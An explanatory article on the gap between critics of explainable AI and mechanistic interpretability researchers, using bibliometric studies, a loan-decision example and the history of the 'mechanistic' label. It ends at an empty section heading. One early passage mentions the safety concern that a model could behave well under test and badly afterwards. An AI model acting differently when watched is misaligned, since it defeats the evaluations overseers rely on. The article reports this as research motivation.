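# Why critics of explainable AI and researchers who study model internals rarely engage

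## The two bodies of research and the words they share

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs, and on how people use those reasons. It is needed because of how developers build AI. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition, turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers set by training on data. Developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A bank whose network advises against a loan may therefore not know why.

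The best-known XAI methods date from 2016 and 2017. In 2016 the European Union also adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and lawyers were soon arguing over whether it gave people a right to an explanation. Critical explainability scholarship grew around the methods and the law. This work questions what such explanations do, for whom and in whose interest, and it comes from science studies, law, philosophy and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems. The main HCI conference is CHI, where a workshop on human-centred explainable AI began in 2021. Critics also publish at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and in law and social science journals. They want explanations to serve the people who receive them. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, would measure success by human experience,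 empowerment and well-being. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, ask whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that a person can do something with it.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, and the community that does this work goes by the same name. Barez and colleagues trace its modern form to visualisation studies published from 2017 in the online publication *Distill*, and to a 2020 research programme called "Circuits". Researchers then moved on to language models, and by mid-2024 their methods worked on networks with billions of parameters. Many of them come to the subject through AI safety and worry that a model could behave well under test and badly afterwards, and that behavioural tests alone would miss this. They publish at machine learning conferences, but also on company websites and web forums, and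 Barez and colleagues mark work that has not been peer reviewed in a separate colour in their overview. An older academic field, NLP interpretability, studies what language models represent and publishes mainly at computational linguistics venues. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the mechanistic community as separate from this field and parallel to it.

The technical researchers do not all have the same aim either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's history by the questions researchers asked. Developers of XAI methods for large networks asked why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic researchers ask how a model solves a whole class of problems, hoping to monitor it, change it or predict what it will do next.

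### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a bank loan. A language model reads her file and recommends refusal, a loan officer looks at the recommendation, and the bank turns her down. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) notes that two US statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, set requirements for notices and reasons after certain adverse credit decisions. What would count as a good reason to give her?

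An HCI researcher would ask who needs the explanation and whether it helps them. The loan officer and the applicant need different things. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, suggest showing the officer earlier borrowers with similar profiles and how they repaid. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) argues that knowing the applicant's credit score resembles Person B's might help an engineer but is almost no use to the applicant.

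HCI researchers answer their questions with evidence about people. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 participants judge loan applications with eleven entries each, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. Some participants explored explanations on a dashboard, and others used a chat assistant. The chat assistant produced limited gains in understanding and trust. Users of both interfaces relied on the AI when they should not have, and a chat assistant powered by a language model made this worse. The researchers chose loans partly because most laypeople can judge them, so the result may not apply to trained loan officers.

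A scholar in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make knowledge and technology and who holds power over them, would start outside the model. They would ask who decided that a language model should read loan files, whose past loans shaped the bank's idea of a good borrower, and who picked the reasons the applicant sees. Their explanation would describe the bank, its suppliers, its records and its incentives. Ehsan and Riedl, who borrow from this tradition, give a similar example. To explain why a facial recognition system misclassified women of colour so often, one can look at who appeared in its training data.

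Legal critics ask whether the applicant can use the explanation to fight the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, so the loan officer's involvement might put the example outside its scope. Where the law allows decisions of this kind, the article guarantees a right to human intervention, a right to state one's view and a right to contest the outcome. The right to an explanation appears only in a recital, which is part of the preamble, and so has long been disputed. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several standard XAI explanations of a credit decision. The experts found them hard to understand and short of information, and they tied legal conformity to whether a person could use the explanation she received to exercise her rights. The study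 drew on nine questionnaires and six interviews, so it is better evidence of how lawyers reason than of how many hold a given view.

A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an input said to have mattered most to the output, such as a red patch over one lung in an X-ray or shading over the line that lists a loan applicant's debts. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced afterward for a model that wasn't built to be understandable. For tables of figures, developers often use SHAP, a related method that gives each entry a score. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to three language models that read loan records with 21 entries each. SHAP replaces entries with those of typical borrowers, in random order, and records how much the predicted chance of repayment changes each time. With four random orders and five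 typical borrowers, the method needed about 4 × (21 + 1) × 5 = 440 runs of the model for each applicant, and the team limited itself to a sample of 250 applicants.

AlMarri and colleagues also asked the models directly. One of them, Gemma-2-9B, answered that a high ratio of debt to income counts against a borrower, but its SHAP scores indicated the opposite at high ratios. The answer has plausibility (it is convincing to a person), but the mismatch is a reason to doubt its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model computed). The mismatch does not prove the answer false, because the team asked about the ratio in general, not about one applicant, and SHAP scores are themselves estimates made without examining the model's internals.

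A mechanistic interpretability researcher would look there. As the file passes through the layers, the network produces long lists of intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. Four terms describe what they do with them:

- A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property out of the activations. Given those numbers and nothing else, it might guess whether the applicant is in debt.
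- A feature is a direction in the activations taken to stand for one concept, such as late payment. The further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the concept is present.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of many. For this file it might list "mortgage", "rural county" and "late payment" out of 16,000 candidates.
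- A circuit is a set of connected model components said to carry out one task, for instance finding the income, comparing it with the loan and passing the result on.

A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. To show use, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, did this for a case much like the refused loan. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that the name suggested a Black applicant in one and a white applicant in the other. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT approved 27.1% of one group and 27.3% of the other, so an audit of its decisions would have found no evidence of bias. Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer, then nearly disappeared in the last.

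Tripathy and Buckmann then replaced the activations *h* in a given layer with *h* + α*μ*, where *μ* is that average difference and α sets the strength. In some middle layers, at α = 40, this turned nearly all of 32 approved applications under white-associated names into refusals. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for refused applications under Black-associated names produced few approvals. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, which suggests that the signal concerns race and not just spelling.

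This is good evidence that the model carries information about race that can decide a case. It is much weaker evidence that race decided any particular case, because forty times the average difference is far more than a name alone produces. In a second model the effect ran in the opposite direction, and in a third the method gave no reliable reversals. SAEs at four layers revealed no feature for race. Other researchers have begun similar work. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) measures how strongly sensitive characteristics register at each layer as a model assesses applicants, and *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) examines how the small model GPT-2 processes complaints about possible lending discrimination.

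None of the five answers can replace another. The experiment by He and colleagues could not have uncovered a hidden signal about race, and the applicant could do little with a vector of activations unless a regulator or a court took an interest. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes how designers can end up with rationales that are faithful to the model but that no one can use, or with user-friendly stories only loosely tied to what the model did.

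### Five words with two meanings

Vocabulary accounts for some of the distance between the groups. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017), Doran, Schulz and Besold searched a decade of conference papers for words such as "explain" and looked at the words nearby. Cognitive scientists wrote about participants and tasks, while researchers in machine learning, language processing and computer vision wrote about models, data and algorithms. The table gives the usual senses of five words today, though individual authors stray from them.

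| Word | In HCI, STS and law | In technical research |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An answer to somebody's why-question, which may satisfy one person and be useless to another | An account of which inputs mattered or what the model computed, right or wrong whoever reads it |
| Transparency | Openness about the whole arrangement: who built the system, who uses it, who answers for it | Access to the model's parameters, activations and mathematics |
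| Interpretability | How well a particular person can make sense of a system | How far researchers can work out a model's behaviour or internals; also the name of the field |
| Evaluation | A study of whether people understand, decide or contest better | A test of whether an account matches the model, often by altering a component and checking the output |
| User | The loan officer or the applicant | Often the researcher or engineer who runs the tool |

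The last row probably causes the most trouble. Ehsan and Riedl describe a high-school student who wants ChatGPT's help with homework, and ask what good it would do him to know what activates neuron 2142. Knowing this wouldn't help him, but the researchers who study such neurons mostly write for one another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) confirms this from the technical side, reporting that developers design mechanistic tools for researchers and that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability results comes from other kinds of method.

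Both groups care whether people can act on what they learn about a model. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. This is fairly close to Ehsan and Riedl's idea of actionability, but the two groups disagree about whose action matters, the developer's or the applicant's.

### Who criticises, and what comes of it

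The critique of explainable AI has at least three sources, which rest on different evidence, though people often speak of it as a single thing.

HCI researchers study how people use explanations, and they report that people misread them or trust them too much, as in the loan experiment. They usually recommend redesigning the explanation or tailoring it to a different audience. Critics in STS and law write about power. Even if an explanation is faithful, clear and well designed, the applicant might still have no way to make the bank reconsider. No experiment with users would refute this argument, because it concerns institutions and rights.

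Technical XAI researchers also criticise their own field. In 2016 the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton complained that interpretability had no agreed meaning and that conference papers nonetheless "wield the term in a quasimathematical way" (quoted by Doran and colleagues). Other machine learning researchers tested popular methods and found some unreliable.

Treating these as the same gives credit to the wrong people. HCI researchers have done the most with the idea that a good explanation depends on its audience, but Doran and colleagues, writing as computer scientists, made the same point in 2017. They observed that a doctor explains a diagnosis to a patient through a few high-level indicators and to a colleague through a technical line of reasoning from symptoms to conclusion. The boundary also doesn't follow university departments. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*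 (2024) describes two cultures within XAI research, one concerned with end users and human values, the other with developers who want to check their models.

Whether technical researchers took up a criticism is a separate question. If they later made the same point and cited the earlier statement, they took up the criticism with credit. If they made the point without citing the earlier statement, they reached it independently. If they did not make the point, they did not take up the criticism.

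Lincroft and colleagues give a small example of borrowing from HCI. HCI designers use "seams" for the boundaries between a system's parts, which interfaces normally hide. Ehsan and other HCI researchers had applied the idea to explainable AI, and Lincroft and colleagues extend it to the inside of a language model, citing the earlier work. By contrast, if a mechanistic researcher warned that people over-trust a neat label on a feature and cited only machine learning papers, that researcher would have reached an old HCI finding independently.

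The test is limited because authors may have read or heard about earlier work without citing it, so "reached independently" describes only the written record. A citation alone also proves little, because papers often cite a dozen works in support of one vague sentence. Deciding whether two papers make the same point takes some judgement too. For example, the claim that a saliency map misleads loan officers is about people, so it differs from the claim that the map misrepresents the network, and either can be true without the other.

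## What the citation and co-authorship counts show

A preliminary search found no published count of how often critical explainability scholars and mechanistic interpretability researchers cite each other. Four published counts measure related things: which works on explanation are cited together, how many XAI papers cite social science, how many test their explanations on people, and who writes papers with whom. They give fairly good evidence that machine learning researchers and HCI researchers worked on explanation separately until about 2018. They are much weaker evidence about mechanistic interpretability, because two predate the "Circuits" programme of 2020 and the other two don't count mechanistic interpretability separately.

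### A map of explanation research in 2018

In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (2018), Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues asked where HCI researchers could contribute to explainable systems. They started with 104 papers they already considered formative. They found another 261 by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, for words such as "interpretable", "black box" and "counterfactuals". After they removed papers that used the words in other senses, such as studies of pupils who explain lessons to themselves, 289 core papers remained. They then used Google Scholar to find 12,412 papers that cited the core papers.

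The team mapped all these papers by co-citation, which occurs when one paper cites two others. Suppose that 50 later papers cite both a medical expert system from the 1980s and a film recommender from the 2000s. Each of the 50 has a line on the map to both. The layout program makes papers repel one another but treats lines like springs, so the 50 shared connections pull the expert system and the recommender closer together than they would otherwise be. This happens even if the recommender's designers never cited the expert system, because later authors found both relevant to the same work.

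Abdul and colleagues identified 28 clusters, mostly by eye, and checked them against an algorithm for finding communities in networks. Research on recommender systems, software agents and devices that sense their surroundings lay near the centre. Researchers in these areas shared ideas. For example, they commonly let users ask a program "why" questions, a technique from software engineering. Recent work on interpretable classifiers and algorithmic fairness lay elsewhere, and the team judged that it was developing mostly on its own.

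On the map, this newer work was also far from older research on explanation. Expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules, had offered explanations since the late 1970s, especially for medical decisions. Methods for explaining classifiers from the mid-2000s were closer to that older research than the newer cluster on interpretable machine learning was. Abdul and colleagues offer three possible reasons, but the map can't show which is right: the old techniques were obsolete, the new researchers had different problems, or they had neglected earlier work.

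Machine learning researchers could have used earlier work from HCI. In 2001 Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards proposed that a device that senses its surroundings should show people what information it holds, where that information came from and how the device uses it. But HCI research had gaps too. Its clusters on interaction design lay far from cognitive psychology and computer science theory, which Abdul and colleagues found curious because HCI researchers pride themselves on borrowing from other fields. They thought designers might be missing something, or the theories might be of little practical help.

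The team used a program that sorts text into topics by the words that tend to occur together. They ran it on abstracts and on the paragraphs that cited the core papers. Researchers working on recommenders and sensing devices strongly emphasized tests with real users. Those working on fairness and interpretable machine learning seemed to validate their methods mainly on widely available datasets.

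This is fairly strong evidence of separation around 2017, since it draws on thousands of authors' choices about what to cite. However, HCI researchers chose many of the core papers themselves and added more when a topic they expected was missing, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the result. Papers from 2016 and 2017 had also had little time to collect citations, so a new area would tend to look isolated even if the people in it read widely. And co-citation shows only that an author mentioned two works in the same paper. A critic who cites SHAP to attack it moves it closer to the critical literature on the map, just as an admirer would, so distance is easier to interpret than closeness.

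### Social science in the reference lists

A year earlier, *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) had examined what XAI researchers cited. Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg worked in a computing school and Piers Howe in a school of psychology. Writing as insiders, they argued that "most of us as AI researchers" were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. Philosophers and psychologists had meanwhile published several hundred articles on how people explain things to one another.

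One finding in those articles is that people who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The woman whose loan the bank refused probably wants to know why it refused her instead of approving her. "You have a mortgage" is a poor answer if most of the people it approved have mortgages too. Another finding is that people explaining an event mention only one or two of its many causes, and tend to choose ones that were abnormal or under someone's control. Miller and colleagues argued that developers could build such findings into their methods, and that ignoring them would often lead to failure.

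To see how many developers had done so, the critics used a reading list of 23 articles on the website of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had compiled it from community suggestions, so the critics did not choose the articles themselves. They left out one item, a psychologist's survey of research on explanation, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be about explainable AI. An article scored 1 if it cited at least one work, based on experiments with people, on how people explain things. It scored 2 if its authors had also derived an algorithm from such work.

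The paper's main text reports that four of the 17 articles cited relevant social science, but its appendix, which lists each score, shows five, four with a score of 1 and one with a 2. Eleven cited none, and for the last article no copy of the reference in question could be found. The appendix describes the article that scored 2 as a survey, although that score, the highest, was meant for articles with an algorithm. Of the 14 articles to which the question about evaluation applied, four used data from studies of human behaviour.

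About three in ten of the articles on a list drawn up by the XAI community cited research on human explanation, and hardly any built on it. Miller and colleagues call their survey a light scan that only illustrates their argument, and 17 articles can't support more than that. An article could also score zero for social science even if its researchers had studied people. LIME, one of the best-known XAI methods, scored zero, although its developers had run a series of experiments on how people judge explanations and the reading list gives a CHI workshop as the place of publication. Miller and colleagues praise this work, but add that many researchers won't always need or be able to do the same, and that existing social science is a sound place to start in those cases.

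### How many papers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, applied the same test of evaluation to a much larger literature. This count concerns human validation, which HCI critics most often ask of XAI researchers, rather than citation.

A librarian helped the team develop search terms for Scopus over three months. They looked for papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" within one word of "AI" or "machine learning". After excluding reviews, they had 18,254 papers. In 253 of these, the title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback". Three people scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic and found a human evaluation in 128 but not in the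 other 109. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives the 0.7% in the headline.

That denominator includes many papers that nobody would expect to contain a user study. A paper that applies SHAP to crop yields and mentions XAI in its abstract counts the same as one that proposes a new way of explaining loan decisions to applicants. The total also includes theoretical papers and papers in which scientists use explanations to study a natural system and can check the results themselves. Suh and colleagues accept that the scientific papers may not need user studies, but believe that such papers are a small minority. The total probably includes few papers on mechanistic interpretability, because that phrase alone doesn't match the search.

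More seriously, the team read only the 253 papers whose abstracts matched its list of phrases, and treated the other 18,001 as having no human evaluation. The list does not include the word "study", so an abstract whose only mention of a human evaluation was "a user study with 40 doctors" would not have matched. If only one in twenty of the unread papers contained a human evaluation, the team would have missed about 900, seven times the number it counted.

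Suh and colleagues partly anticipate this. They point out that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. But the reviews they cite suggest a larger error. Meike Nauta and colleagues (2023) examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated with users. Lindsay Wells and Tomasz Bednarz (2021) read 25 papers on explanations for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and found user testing in eight. Miller and colleagues found it in four out of 14. All three samples are far smaller than Suh and colleagues' 18,254 papers, and top conferences may have higher standards than the rest of the literature, but in each case somebody looked at the papers. The true share is probably much closer to a fifth than to 1%. Most XAI papers still don't test their explanations on people,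 so the critics' main point holds.

Some of the 128 evaluations were also poor. Thirteen papers did not give the number of participants, and several relied on two or three experts. Many authors asked people little more than whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

Of the 253 papers in Suh and colleagues' study, 11 cited Miller and colleagues' 2017 article. Six of those 11 tested their explanations on people, about the same rate as the rest. Papers that cited the criticism were therefore not noticeably more likely to act on it, although 11 papers are too few to be sure. Even a sympathetic citation doesn't guarantee a close reading, since Suh and colleagues write that none of the article's 23 papers included any empirical testing, while its appendix lists five that did.

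### Who writes papers with whom

In the most recent count, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined whether researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics write papers together. They use "safety" to mean technical work on keeping advanced systems under control, and "ethics" to mean work on fairness, accountability and present harms. This division is close to the one between mechanistic researchers and critics of explanation, since safety motivates many mechanistic researchers and many of the critics publish at FAccT, which Roytburg and Miller count as an ethics venue.

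Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, nine of them general conferences on AI, machine learning or language processing and three specialised in ethics or safety. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those whose main subject was something else. This left 6,442 papers. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They classified authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers.

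They built the network from the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of ties stay within safety or within ethics, and describe this as collaboration among authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". By their own definitions this can't be right. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have shared a paper, because it would need to have both only safety keywords and only ethics keywords. All ties among pure authors would therefore stay within one group, and the figure would be 100%.

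The published figures suggest what happened. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties are with other ethics researchers. In a network with just two groups, every tie between them appears once in each group's total. For each such tie there must then be 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 ties within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share of ties that stay inside a group is

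(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831,

which is exactly the published 83.1%. Every author in the calculation therefore seems to have been on one side or the other. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, were mixed. Most likely the researchers assigned them to whichever side their keywords favoured, and the 83.1% describes people who lean towards safety or ethics, many of whom have published on both.

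Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed inside a group, compared with the roughly half expected if authors had chosen partners without regard to field. Part of the excess comes from the method, however. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper creates a tie between them and also moves both of their scores towards safety. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling breaks this link between ties and labels, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the 83.1% the link produced.

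Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that the connections between safety and ethics depend on very few people. The abstract attributes more than 85% of these connections to 5% of papers, but the results concern authors. For each pair of a safety author and an ethics author, Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%, so almost all of the concentration arises because a few prolific authors link everyone in this network, whatever their field.

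Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors are connected by a short chain of co-authorship. Each step in the table below is one co-authored paper.

| Length of chain | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The researchers emphasise that the five-step figure for mixed pairs (one ethics and one safety researcher), 16.9%, is lower than the 21.5% they would expect with random labels. But it is also slightly higher than the figure for two ethics researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed camps. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for same-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

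The choice of keywords matters most when measuring the separation between critics of explanation and mechanistic researchers. "Interpretability", "explainability" and "mechanistic interpretability" are all on the safety list, so a FAccT paper that criticizes explainability methods is classified as safety for using that word, and probably as mixed if it also mentions regulation or accountability. Its author could be placed in the same group as a circuits researcher, and a paper they wrote together would then count as evidence of insularity.

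The count also omits CHI, so most HCI research on explanation is outside the data. It leaves out company websites, web forums and preprints too, where mechanistic researchers publish much of their work. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citation data noisy, but they acknowledge that it measures collaboration and that people may read and use each other's work without writing together. Their count provides moderate evidence that safety and ethics researchers prefer to collaborate within their own groups, but very little evidence about who reads whose work.

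### A spot check of one survey

Without a direct count, one can at least look for a few well-known critical works in an influential technical survey. Sharkey and colleagues are a good choice because their January 2025 survey has nearly thirty authors, including researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The check covered four items:

- Tim Miller's 2019 survey of what the social sciences say about explanation: cited.
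- Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's 2018 article on the limits of transparency: cited.
- The 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues of how data scientists use interpretability tools: not cited.
- Any work by Ehsan and Riedl: not cited.

Both citations appear near the end of the survey, in a discussion of social and philosophical problems. The survey cites Ananny and Crawford for a specific warning, that people can use selective transparency to mislead. It adopts their criticism and credits them, but only in one sentence. Miller's article is one of three cited for the complaint that researchers have graded interpretability tools too leniently. That sentence doesn't mention his main subject, how people ask for and choose explanations.

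Sharkey and colleagues cite some other critics on the same pages. They quote the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argued in 2020 that focusing on interpretability restricts the search for solutions to problems such as unfairness. They also cite Andrew Smart and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) for the point that whether an interpretation is correct can depend on how people developed and deployed the model.

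Human-computer interaction (HCI) research on users has had less influence. The survey's short section on HCI recommends a dashboard that would show chatbot users the internal features behind an answer. Sharkey and colleagues write that seeing inside a network helps end users trust it to the right degree, but they cite no study for this. The claim is doubtful, because in the loan experiment by He and colleagues, published the same year, people who explored explanations on a dashboard relied on the AI when they should not have.

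In their later survey, Barez and colleagues deliberately try to connect mechanistic interpretability with earlier research. Their history of the field goes back to work on simple networks in 1969 and covers probes, computer vision, the debate over saliency maps and the mathematics behind SAEs. It includes only technical work and leaves out HCI, law and STS, though elsewhere they list human interpretability among five dimensions on which researchers should evaluate mechanistic claims.

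There are other signs of contact. Ehsan and Riedl's question about neuron 2142 implies that they knew of attempts to explain individual neurons, and Lincroft and colleagues borrowed the idea of seams from HCI.

Four works and one reference list are too few to estimate a citation rate. A survey may omit an HCI paper because its authors preferred another on the same subject, and Sharkey and colleagues were mainly writing about open technical problems. Their list rules out the strongest claim about the gap, that mechanistic researchers have never read the critics. It is consistent with a weaker claim, that they cite critics when they discuss the field's place in society but seldom when they write about how people will use their tools.

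## How the name "mechanistic interpretability" divided researchers with similar methods

Mechanistic researchers also overlooked work much closer to their own than HCI. By the late 2010s, NLP interpretability researchers were probing language models, studying single neurons and altering activations to see what changed. When the mechanistic community turned to language models in 2021, many of its members did not know or did not cite this work. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both published in the older field, trace the split through how the word "mechanistic" was used.

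### A name for people who distrusted saliency maps

In the late 2010s Chris Olah worked at Google Brain, where many of his colleagues were deeply sceptical of saliency maps. He later recalled a senior colleague telling him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah was instead studying how a network's weights (the numbers that fix how strongly one neuron affects another) add up to an algorithm, and he wanted a name for this work that would persuade such sceptics to take a second look. The "Circuits" articles, which he and other OpenAI researchers began publishing in March 2020, introduced the name "mechanistic interpretability" to the public.

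The name suited computer vision, which dominated machine learning at the time. At ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference. Vision researchers mostly used "interpretability" to mean saliency maps, and tracing a curve detector through its weights was very different from that.

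In 2021 several of the Circuits researchers, by then at Anthropic, moved from image models to language models. The contrast with saliency maps no longer held there, because NLP researchers had rarely relied on them. NLP researchers had been publishing analyses of neural language models since at least 2016. Their workshop, BlackBoxNLP, began in 2018, and ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, gave them their own track in 2020.

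Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with discoveries. The best known concerns induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given the letters "ABABA", some attention heads (components that draw information from earlier text) find a previous A, while others attend to the letter that followed it, and the model predicts B. NLP researchers had described what individual heads do, but not how pairs of them work together. Even so, the discovery extended an existing line of research, and the researchers who made it came from outside that line.

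### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found researchers using the word in four ways:

- **Narrow technical:** research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network. Changing a loan model's activations and watching its decisions would qualify.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals. A probe that reads an applicant's debts out of the activations would qualify, even if nobody tests whether the model uses them.
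- **Narrow cultural:** any research by people from the mechanistic community, whatever their method.
- **Broad cultural:** all interpretability research, especially on language models.

A few researchers want an even stricter standard that requires a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude the account of induction heads, which does not explain how the model recognises the repetition or how it turns the result into a prediction.

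The narrow cultural meaning divided researchers most. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, declined to define the field strictly and wrote that it "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which ones matter. Nanda classed it as mechanistic, but not ROME, the paper he credited with the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace activation patching further back, to two papers from 2020. Mechanistic researchers have since also adopted gradient-based attribution, which belongs to the family of saliency methods that Olah had wanted to leave behind.

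This history is partly circular because Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community by the lead authors' networks and background. Their sorting therefore can't establish that the label follows social ties. Nanda's guide is better evidence, because he is an insider who drew that boundary for his own purposes.

When mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media about overlooked earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper on reading and controlling language models failed to engage with about five years of work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many claims in another piece had already appeared elsewhere and that omitting such work was "not atypical".

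These posts are good evidence of resentment but weaker evidence of how often mechanistic papers overlooked earlier work, which nobody counted. The parallels Saphra and Wiegreffe list are more persuasive. NLP researchers were publishing on sparse representations of words by 2018, five years before Anthropic's results prompted a rush of work on SAEs, and had already argued at length about weak baselines for probes. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts the criticism and lists the resulting problems, including missed literature, accidental redefinitions, rediscovered techniques and overlooked baselines. But it relies partly on Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it endorses the criticism without independently measuring the problem.

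### Why the two groups did not meet

Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers did not know the community existed. Mechanistic researchers may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

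Searches of academic databases still find little of this work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning" alone. The true ratio must be less lopsided, because such databases omit forum posts and some authors use mechanistic methods without the name, but an academic who searched in the usual way would still have found very little.

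Some researchers also had a reason not to publish, because understanding a network might help people build a stronger one and so speed up dangerous capabilities. According to a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study*, this worry grew after safety researchers on Twitter interpreted a paper on a model called H3 as a capabilities advance from interpretability. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan then wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023). Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the post as advocacy against publication, which overstates its position. Hobbhahn and Chan argued that the answer depended on how much each result would help safety compared with capabilities. One commenter went further and preferred workshops "where you choose who to invite". Nobody has shown how many results researchers withheld, so this worry is probably a smaller cause than the forums.

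Newcomers often entered the field without studying in a university department, where they might have read the older literature. Since 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, has been a main route into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. The earliest language-model papers on popular tutorials' reading lists dated from 2021 or 2022. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who has criticised the community from within, reported in 2023 that he often heard its members advise junior researchers to read little and start a project.

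Funding also contributed to the divide. Charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts extinction risk from AI among its main concerns, gave millions to mechanistic interpretability research. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), a feature in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that the same donors pay for much of the training, including the MATS program, where applications rose about twentyfold in three years. The article discloses that one of those donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

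Many safety researchers believed they had no time for journals. Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Time pressure is at most a partial explanation for the divide, because academics in machine learning were also in a hurry, but they posted preprints, which others can find and cite. Working quickly also doesn't prevent researchers from citing older papers, such as those from 2018.

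In 2023, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, collected more telling reasons from safety researchers outside academia. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were all too busy.

Academics also avoided the safety community. Krueger recalls that most of them dismissed it as "very fringe" until quite recently, and Saphra compares their wariness to the suspicion you feel when someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion". ACL's preprint rules also discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting there until the organisation changed the rules in 2024.

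Nearly all of this evidence is testimony from people who took part. It is plausible and mostly consistent, but it can't show how much each cause contributed.

### Casper's example: entanglement under new names

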